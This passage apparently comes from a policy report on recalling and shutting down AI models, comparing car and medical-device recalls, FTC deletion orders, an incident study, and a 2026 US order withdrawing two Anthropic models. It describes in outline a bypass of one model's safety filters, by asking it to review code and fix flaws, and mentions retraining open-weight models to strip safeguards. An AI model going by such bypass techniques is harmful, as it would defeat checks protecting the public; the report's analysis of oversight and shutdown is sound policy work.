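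Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but on 12 December 2023 it filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, as it wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), its filing with NHTSA. The update enlarged the warnings on some models and tightened the checks on the driver's attention just after Autopilot starts and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting in which accidentally overriding the steering also turns off the speed control, so that the car slows down and the driver notices.

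Tesla had repaired 90% of the cars with the update by its first quarterly report in spring 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V-838* (2026). When owners have to take their cars to a garage, a quarter or more of the cars commonly go unrepaired.

It is much less clear whether the update worked. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another, called a recall query, into the repair. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the agency's concerns. The agency had found 20 crashes of repaired cars, in the same three patterns as before. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference between repaired and unrepaired cars in when the warnings began. Owners had to find the new optional setting in a menu, and they could change it back while driving.

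Twenty crashes do not prove that the repair failed, because Teslas cover enormous distances and nobody expected the update to prevent every collision. Judging the repair requires comparing crashes per mile with and without it. Only Tesla had the mileage, so NHTSA demanded the figures for each week. The agency also asked why Tesla had released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes without filing them as recalls. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

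The Tesla case is the best evidence that recall law adds something to ordinary patching. Tesla thought its system was adequate but changed it under pressure from a regulator that could have ordered a recall. The update came only after 28 months of pressure, and cars kept crashing in the meantime.

### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision of this kind. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise had halted driverless service everywhere else. It never resumed carrying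 passengers without a driver, so the change was never tested in that service.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offers much more evidence. It is also a closer parallel to a company that hosts its own AI model, because Waymo owns all its cars, knows which software each runs and can update them without asking anybody. It has filed at least eight recalls since February 2024. The third covered 1,212 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). The latest two, in November 2026, covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

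| Filed | Vehicles | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was under tow | Better prediction of how towed vehicles move |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | More caution around poles, and new maps |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Minor crashes with obstacles in the road | Newer software, first released in November 2024 |
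| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Cars no longer move off to avoid blocking a bus that is showing its stop signals |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, cars slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final fix is ready |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Better recognition of the zones, and lower speeds near them |
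| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Cars drove in closed freeway lanes and did not stay stopped for police hand signals | An update for hand signals; the fix for closed lanes was still in development |

Waymo's school-bus recall is the best documented. American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo's software also had a rule against obstructing buses. In August 2025 the company released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently, and some cars that had stopped for a bus then drove on because the software determined that they were blocking it. Waymo traced the fault in October, the month NHTSA opened an investigation, and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. By then, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the repairs were complete and there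 were no owners to notify.

The filing itself did not make any car safer, but it required Waymo to disclose which release had caused the fault, when the first violation occurred, how many citations followed (twelve) and when it finished the repair.

Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused because it believed its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its cars continued to pass school buses illegally. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report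 by federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true, since the update may well have fixed the fault Waymo had diagnosed but left other causes, such as a remote worker misreading a picture. Without a repair date on file, NHTSA would have found it much harder to separate old failures from new ones.

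The flood recall followed the same course, but Waymo had no final fix when it filed. After a car without passengers drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company restricted its fleet the same day, keeping cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records these restrictions as an interim measure, and NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe a final fix. Later in May, a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the official warning went out, and several Waymo cars got stuck. One passenger's 20-minute trip took two and a half hours, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), and Waymo suspended service in the city. In November it paused service in San Francisco after much the same happened there, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San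 Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The recall concerned only faster roads, so some of these cars may have had a different problem.

### What took the cars off the road

Recalled cars usually stay in service, and the robotaxis were taken off the road only when someone other than NHTSA decided to do it. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. Waymo stopped driving on freeways the next day and resumed on 25 June, while it was rolling out new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed a week later, records decisions that Waymo had already made and carried out.

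The repair did not prevent further incidents in construction zones, and in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States and filed another recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

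Waymo, like Cruise in 2023, lost access to the road because California controlled its licence to drive there. Recall law supplied the documentation. The Commission has no such licence to suspend for general-purpose models. Its nearest equivalent is a request under Article 93 to restrict a model.

### AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls by how dangerous the product is. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to harm anyone. As with cars, a recall can mean correcting the product on site, so a hospital may install new software and keep the machine.

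Manufacturers carry out almost all of these recalls themselves. If they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health, they must normally report it to the FDA within ten working days. The agency can order a recall but very rarely does. By statute, if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, it must first order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After giving the company a hearing, it can then order a recall, though not from hospitals if removing the device would endanger patients more than leaving it there. This exception addresses the concern about withdrawing triage software in the middle of a busy day. The AI Act has no equivalent beyond the general principle of proportionality.

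Companies cooperate with the FDA over existing products partly because they will need its approval for new ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studied the agency as a model for regulating AI, found that its power is strongest before a drug or device reaches the market and much weaker afterwards. By contrast, a model provider in the EU does not need the Commission's approval to release its next model.

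*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these, and delay or loss of function caused 44. Manufacturers attributed another 27 to physical or biochemical hazards, which have little to do with software.

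Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k). This route lets a company sell a device that is substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without a trial on patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. This fits the idea that weak testing lets faults through, though an observational study cannot establish it.

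When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall stays open until it is formally ended, so some of the devices may already have been fixed. Even so, the figures suggest that a recall can take a long time when customers have to install the correction themselves.

Lee and colleagues' totals count each pairing of a recall with a device, so one fault shared by ten devices counts ten times. They leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, which may be most updates, and include little follow-up on devices cleared after 2022. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures. The study cannot show how many recalls arose from the AI itself, because a scanner with one AI feature counts as an AI-enabled device whichever part fails.

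### Two European cases

EU law on medical devices works similarly. A manufacturer that corrects a device already in use to prevent serious harm must report the correction to the authorities and send users a safety notice, even if the correction is a software update. Outside medicine, two cases show how much outcomes can differ when European authorities act against faulty software.

In 2019, Icelandic authorities, which apply the EU's product safety rules, ordered the recall of the Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch with a GPS tracker. Its app exchanged data with the company's server without encryption, so a stranger could have located a child or made the watch call another number. The German seller, Enox, disputed the finding. The fault was in the software, so a company able to secure the connection could in principle have kept the watches in use.

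In September 2023 France's radio-frequency agency, ANFR, stopped sales of the iPhone 12 because it had measured radiation above the legal limit in a test that simulates holding the phone or carrying it in a pocket. It told Apple to correct the phones already sold or face a recall. Apple disputed the test but released a software update for French users, and sales resumed about six weeks after the order. Like Tesla, Apple had not thought a repair necessary, but a deadline and a ban on sales produced one far faster than the 28 months NHTSA took. ANFR had a somewhat easier task, because a phone's radiation is much easier to measure than a driver's attention.

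### What would carry over to a general-purpose model

Of the recall practices for cars and medical devices, the public defect report would be the best suited to AI models. A model provider could state which version introduced a fault, when it learned of the first incident, what it changed and when it finished. If the provider of a faulty triage model had to publish this, the maker of an app that sorts ambulance calls could check whether it was using the affected version. The EU's Code of Practice does not require companies to publish their incident reports. Some reports would need to be delayed, because describing a way around a model's safeguards before the fix is ready would help people use it.

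Regulators could also check the repair, which is easier for software models than for cars. The AI Office could run the same thousand nurses' notes through the old and new versions and compare the rankings within a day, if the company had kept the old version, whereas NHTSA had to ask Tesla for months of mileage data. But such a test covers only the fault that somebody has diagnosed, and the school bus case illustrates the risk of relying on it. The AI Office would need to keep collecting incident reports after the repair and investigate their causes afresh.

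Deciding which changes count as recalls would be harder. Providers alter hosted models often, and requiring a formal filing for every change would make the important ones hard to spot. Leaving the choice to the company would invite disputes like the one between NHTSA and Tesla over updates that Tesla did not label as recalls. One workable rule would be to require a filing for any change made in response to a serious incident, whatever the company calls it.

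The standard for a defect in a car is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to judge it by. For much the same reason, the AI Now Institute doubts that the FDA's approach would suit such models. The problem is smaller once an incident has identified a dangerous use, because the Commission would then only have to judge a single use, as the FDA does.

Restricting use while the company works on a repair did more for safety in the short run than most of the updates did, and it is the least regulated part of the American record. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez surveyed forty AI instruments and found none that fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. Waymo decided on its own in June that its cars could return to the freeways, and within five months California had ordered them off. If the Commission asked a provider to bar medical uses of a model, it could specify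 in the same request which test results would end the restriction.

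## Whether a model can be withdrawn once it is released

Waymo could take its cars off the freeways within a day because it controls them all. The provider of a general-purpose model may control all, some or none of the copies, depending on how it released the model.

### Measures short of a shutdown

The idea that a provider should be able to pull back a released model in stages owes much to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), who borrowed it in *Deployment corrections* from the way security teams respond to computer break-ins. That year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had discussed with a US senator the need for ways to recall dangerous models. On O'Brien and colleagues' list, a provider can:

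- restrict users, by blocking some people or keeping access only for an approved list;
- restrict frequency, for example by capping requests per hour;
- restrict capabilities, for example by filtering the model's answers;
- restrict uses, for example by banning high-stakes applications or cutting the model's access to other software;
- shut the model down, which can mean taking it off the market, cutting the power, destroying it, or keeping it offline until an independent reviewer approves its return.

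A provider can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, people use a model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The provider lowers the hourly limit for everyone except customers on a list it drew up earlier, such as emergency services. Such a list would partly address the worry about hospitals losing their triage software, but only if the provider draws it up before the incident.

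O'Brien and colleagues expected shutdowns to become harder over time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other companies had built much on either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed as unsolved the problem of shutting down a model without disrupting the services that depend on it.

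In 2026 providers seem better prepared to retire an old model than to stop a dangerous one. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four vendors had only some of the written procedures needed for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and closing a whole platform in a catastrophe. OpenAI, for example, emails customers and posts a notice before it retires a model. Advance notice suits a retirement, but it would leave a dangerous model running until the notice period ended.

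A model is easiest to correct before release. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. According to *The Law of Stop*, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, while development continued.

### What a recall can reach

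If company A runs its model only on its own servers, it can cut off or update every customer at once. Restricting only some of them is harder. To stop hospitals from using the faulty triage model, A has to know which of its customers are hospitals, and O'Brien and colleagues note that restrictions by use require identity checks. People who reach the model through someone else's app are even harder to identify.

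A restriction can also block the people it should protect. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first gave the attack records, which covered more than 17,000 events, to commercial hosted models. The models refused to analyse them because they contained real attack commands, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The company completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines. This supports critics who expect restrictions to push users towards models outside the provider's control, although Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards and having a vetted model in reserve.

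Many customers buy access through another firm's cloud, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Whether A can stop its model there depends on its contract and on who holds the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Beyond Training* reports that Google's terms include special consent and revocation procedures for some models, among them Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. An Article 93 request goes to the model's provider, so if a cloud company runs its own copy, A has to get that company to act, and their contract would limit how quickly the model could be recalled. For this reason O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to be careful about partners that hold a model's parameters.

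A provider can usually still switch off a model that a customer has built into a product, but the product may stop working. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted contracts to allow the provider to restrict the model, and wanted customers to have a fallback. For company B's hiring tool, that could be a second model from another supplier, tested beforehand. Without one, B would have to choose and test a replacement while its own customers waited.

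The AI Act can also require a company to recall a system that it cannot shut down itself. If employer C puts its own name on B's hiring tool, C becomes the provider under Article 25 and, from December 2027, must recall the tool if it breaks the Act, even though B may still be running the software. B must cooperate and give C reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that these duties mainly concern proving that the tool meets the rules, and that none requires B to help C stop it.

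AI agents, which are products that act by themselves, are harder to halt because stopping the model may leave the rest of the product running. Perez counts at least six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If a customer cuts the agent's access to one tool, its program may try another route.

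A model installed on a phone, car or hospital scanner keeps working without the provider's servers. The device's maker can replace or disable it if the device connects to the internet and accepts the update. Tesla's Autopilot update reached nearly all its cars this way, but corrections that hospitals had to install themselves seem to have taken much longer. A recall of an installed model would probably reach most copies eventually but miss devices that are offline or whose owners refuse updates. A provider that licensed its model to the device's maker would also need that company's help.

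Nobody can fully recall an open-weight model, because anyone may have downloaded the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is no way to roll back all existing copies, and that developers cannot guarantee that users will install a corrected version. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically for that purpose. A theft or leak has the same effect as a release. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a developer whose parameters leak cannot shut down the systems that others build with them.

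If asked, the provider could still take down the official download, publish a warning and release a repaired version. If the triage model played down women's symptoms, responsible software makers would install the repaired version once they heard about it. But a warning that the model helps people write malicious code would reach the very people who want that ability.

Download sites could limit the spread in both cases. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from search results for a person's name, even if the original page stayed online. Perez describes this as control through a hub. Removing a model from the main download sites would similarly stop casual users from finding it, though a determined person could get a copy elsewhere. None of the forty instruments in his survey is addressed to these sites.

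Tracing copies is a partial remedy. Developers can hide a signal in a model or its output to make modified versions recognisable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that such signals are harder to keep intact once people can alter the model. It suggests that developers also monitor publicly hosted modified versions and look at how people misuse comparable hosted models.

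Open-weight models are the best argument against relying on recall, and Maldonado concludes that any evaluation of them should take place before publication. They are a weaker argument against a power to recall hosted models, although they may limit how long a recall helps. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. Restricting a dangerous capability in a hosted model may therefore help for only months before a downloadable model offers the same capability, but hospitals and power companies can use that time to fix their software.

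### Whether anyone can check a deletion

Cutting off access to a model leaves it on its provider's servers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has several times ordered companies to delete models, starting with the data firm Cambridge Analytica in 2019.

Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, used its customers' pictures to train facial recognition without proper consent. In 2021 the FTC gave it ninety days to delete the face data and any model developed with it, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. The company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so. The law firm Mintz (2024) takes the report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but it proves only that the company swore to the deletion. Perez explains that an outsider could hardly confirm it, because someone can copy a model's parameters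 quickly and further training can make a copy difficult to recognise.

The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, came closer to a product recall. In December 2023, the FTC accused it of using facial recognition in hundreds of stores without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. The alleged wrong was the unfair use of the technology, whereas earlier cases had concerned how a company obtained its data (Frazier and Lee 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*). The order barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. According to the FTC, Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

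Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, argues that orders to delete an AI model fall into two kinds of remedy. Margot Kaminski summarizes the argument in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Deleting a model because a company trained it on unlawful data takes away a wrongful gain. Deleting a model because its use hurts people resembles a recall, which depends on a pattern of dangerous defects and does not require wrongdoing. Recalls also range from a warning label to a repair to an end to sales, and Lee thinks remedies for AI should be as varied.

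The comparison has a limit that matters for the EU, because Rite Aid had to delete only algorithms derived from its own photographs. That deletion requirement would not cover a face-recognition model that another company had trained on other pictures, even if that model had caused the false matches. The order stopped the harmful use through its five-year ban, which did not require anyone to find and destroy every copy.

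Lee also warns that deleting a widely used model can hurt many innocent companies while barely affecting the one at fault. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, another law professor, objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a small amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting a whole model. He would first ask how much of the model's value came from that data and whether retraining or filtering could solve the problem. Both objections apply to the fifty products built on the triage model, and they favour letting a regulator choose among remedies over prescribing one in law.

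Machine unlearning, which removes only the harmful part of what a model has learned, would spare the other products, but it is hard to verify. One common test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes the results for language models as weak and confounded. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) offers a stronger check by comparing the altered model with one retrained without the records, but only for data added in a late stage of training. A model that passes may still be influenced by those records. Reuel and colleagues add that a model may lose a concept in English but keep it in another language.

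A corrected model helps only if customers receive it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that one proposed system for proving unlearning cannot show that the provider serves users the updated model.

A recall is easier to check than a deletion. The AI Office could buy access to the triage model through an ordinary customer account, send it the nurses' notes that exposed the fault, and see whether the August version still answers. The Office also has good reason not to ask for deletion at first, because investigators need the faulty version to find the cause and to test the repair against it. The American kill-switch bill would require companies to preserve a stopped model for similar reasons. Deletion makes more sense after that work is done, when the remaining worry is that someone will steal the model or quietly bring it back.

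### What stopped harmful AI in practice

*The Law of Stop* also contains the largest study of whether anyone stops AI systems that cause harm. Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that a non-profit maintains from published reports. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each incident separately under written rules. After he removed 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

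The two models agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what had stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether stopping it would have been feasible. Corrected for chance agreement, the last figure is 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by fixed rules, and resolved whatever remained against his own thesis. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

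Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%). This number probably overstates the problem, because the database collects failures, and an incident that someone quietly prevented is unlikely to make the news. The definition of a stop is also strict and a little inconsistent. When a security robot ran into a child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counted no stop because the harm was over. But he did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

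Among the 241 stops, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, public agencies acted in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32. Agencies and courts together made about four in ten of the stops, which supports giving public bodies the power to act. Companies acting on their own were the largest group, as defenders of negotiation would expect, though the study does not show how many of them feared an order.

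Perez then asked what could have ended the 972 incidents that nobody stopped. He found none in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. These cases are the study's best evidence for a duty to act, since a power to stop a system makes no difference if its holder doesn't use it. They are also the least certain, because the two models disagreed in 273 cases about whether a stop was available or only possible, and Perez counted it as available where no other rule settled the matter. Many of those who failed to act may have been companies, so the figure is weak evidence of how regulators use their discretion.

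In the other 632 cases a stop was possible, but according to Perez, 506 lacked the legal authority for it and 126 lacked the technical means. One of his examples is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Researchers and defendants challenged it for years, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

This result favours advocates of a binding power, but it depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lack a right to have the material removed across borders. He acknowledges that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content beforehand, and that a reader who gives this more weight would call many of the cases technical. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 as technical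 would leave 257 legal gaps and 375 technical ones, reversing the overall majority. The two models' agreement on these cases is not independent evidence for the legal label, because both were following the same instruction. Perez has no agreement rate for the choice between legal and technical.

The incidents date from 2003 to 2026, mostly before any AI law applied, and come from many countries. They support creating a US power to stop AI systems, but in the EU they mainly support using the existing power.

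The pattern changes with the type of harm and with how independently the system acts. The table sorts the same 632 incidents by each.

| | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **By independence** | | |
| System does not act by itself | 467 | 71 |
| System assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
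| System acts by itself over several steps | 5 | 30 |

Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory, and the models were least reliable at assessing a system's independence. Still, the differences are large. Where people were physically hurt, or the system acted on its own, the technical means to stop it were usually missing. This supports critics who doubt that a legal order would have helped in the most dangerous cases. It also supports the part of the American bill that would require companies to build the means of stopping a model before an incident occurs. Neither a duty to recall nor a discretionary power provides those means.

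There is little evidence about the kind of AI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Of the 30 systems that acted by themselves and lacked a technical stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Among the 51 physical harms, 18 involved chatbots and similar programs, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. A provider can switch a chatbot off, but there was no reliable way to notice a dangerous conversation in time.

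## What happened when the United States forced a model offline

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, though no American law provides for recalling an AI model. Anthropic controlled access to both models, so they were about as easy to withdraw as models can be.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure.

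Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's filters and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the government's reaction to a phone call on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials while discussing something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation.

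At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign staff. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched both models off for everyone.

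A provider can therefore withdraw a hosted model worldwide in under five hours. Anthropic was that fast only because it withdrew the models completely. It could not carry out the government's narrower order to exclude foreigners.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

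### How dangerous the models were

The government has not published its evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of its case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares with Anthropic's account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a bypass serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or pull the model. One official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as a similar threat because they fell short of Mythos (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

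Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, it described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask.

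Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this technique, because it named the models it tested and the government has not explained why it thinks the comparison is wrong. But Amazon's report was about Fable 5's filters, and the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, so officials may have had wider concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

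Nobody has shown that the withdrawal prevented an attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no bypass that had led to harm, but attacks can take longer than three days to surface. To judge the benefit, one would need to know what attackers would have done with Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July that they could not have done with another model. The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, who were using it to look for flaws to fix.

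The dispute led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. Like Tesla with Autopilot, Anthropic had not thought a repair necessary until a regulator insisted. It probably could have built the filter without taking the models offline, but the shutdown gave it a strong reason to hurry. The Commerce Department had found the old safeguards inadequate, but its own testing centre examined both the old and new ones and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

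### A recall without a recall law

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

The legal basis was weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but its restrictions applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if that power covered the models, it is doubtful that answering a user's question exports anything, because the user never receives the model's parameters and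 the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some answers could count as controlled technical information, such as those that help someone build a cyber weapon. That would justify controlling dangerous answers better than it would justify banning all foreign access. The ban depends on showing that Anthropic's filters don't work. He also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

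Anthropic and the government disagree about how much notice the company had. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. On either account, Anthropic had less than a day between the first warning and the order. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and officials had not objected.

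The letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Anthropic had received only oral evidence by the time it complied. Kessler told Congress that other departments did not formally review the decision and that the law did not require them to. On 18 June, two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what would end the restriction and who would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the four, Ted Lieu, later sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and another, Jay Obernolte, sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

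The order would have been hard to challenge in court because the export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of government agencies. A challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, the legal-software company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the statutes. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left a judge little reason to rule on that argument.

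The conditions for the models' return are the least clear part of the episode. In a letter of 26 June, which Axios saw and reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on protocols and releases. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". When he lifted the controls, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Anthropic announced the new filter the same day and promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models, share information about bypasses and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

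Outsiders cannot tell which of these the government required. If the filter was enough, another company in the same position would know to repair its safeguards, but if the promises mattered more, it would do better to build good relations with officials before a release. Kessler's testimony suggests the promises mattered more, because he said companies now knew that the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing scheme. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme, which the administration reportedly finalised in August but did not publish, is voluntary in name only.

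One good feature of the return was that access came back in stages and after a demonstrated fix, as Perez observes in *The Law of Stop*.

### What EU law would have required

The EU would have had to follow a stricter procedure than the United States did, though not always a clearer standard. The Commission could not have requested anything in June because its powers over models began on 2 August. The table compares the American order with the two EU routes as they now stand. It omits the Commission's disputed interim measures.

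| | US order of June 2026 | EU order against a high-risk system | EU request about a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
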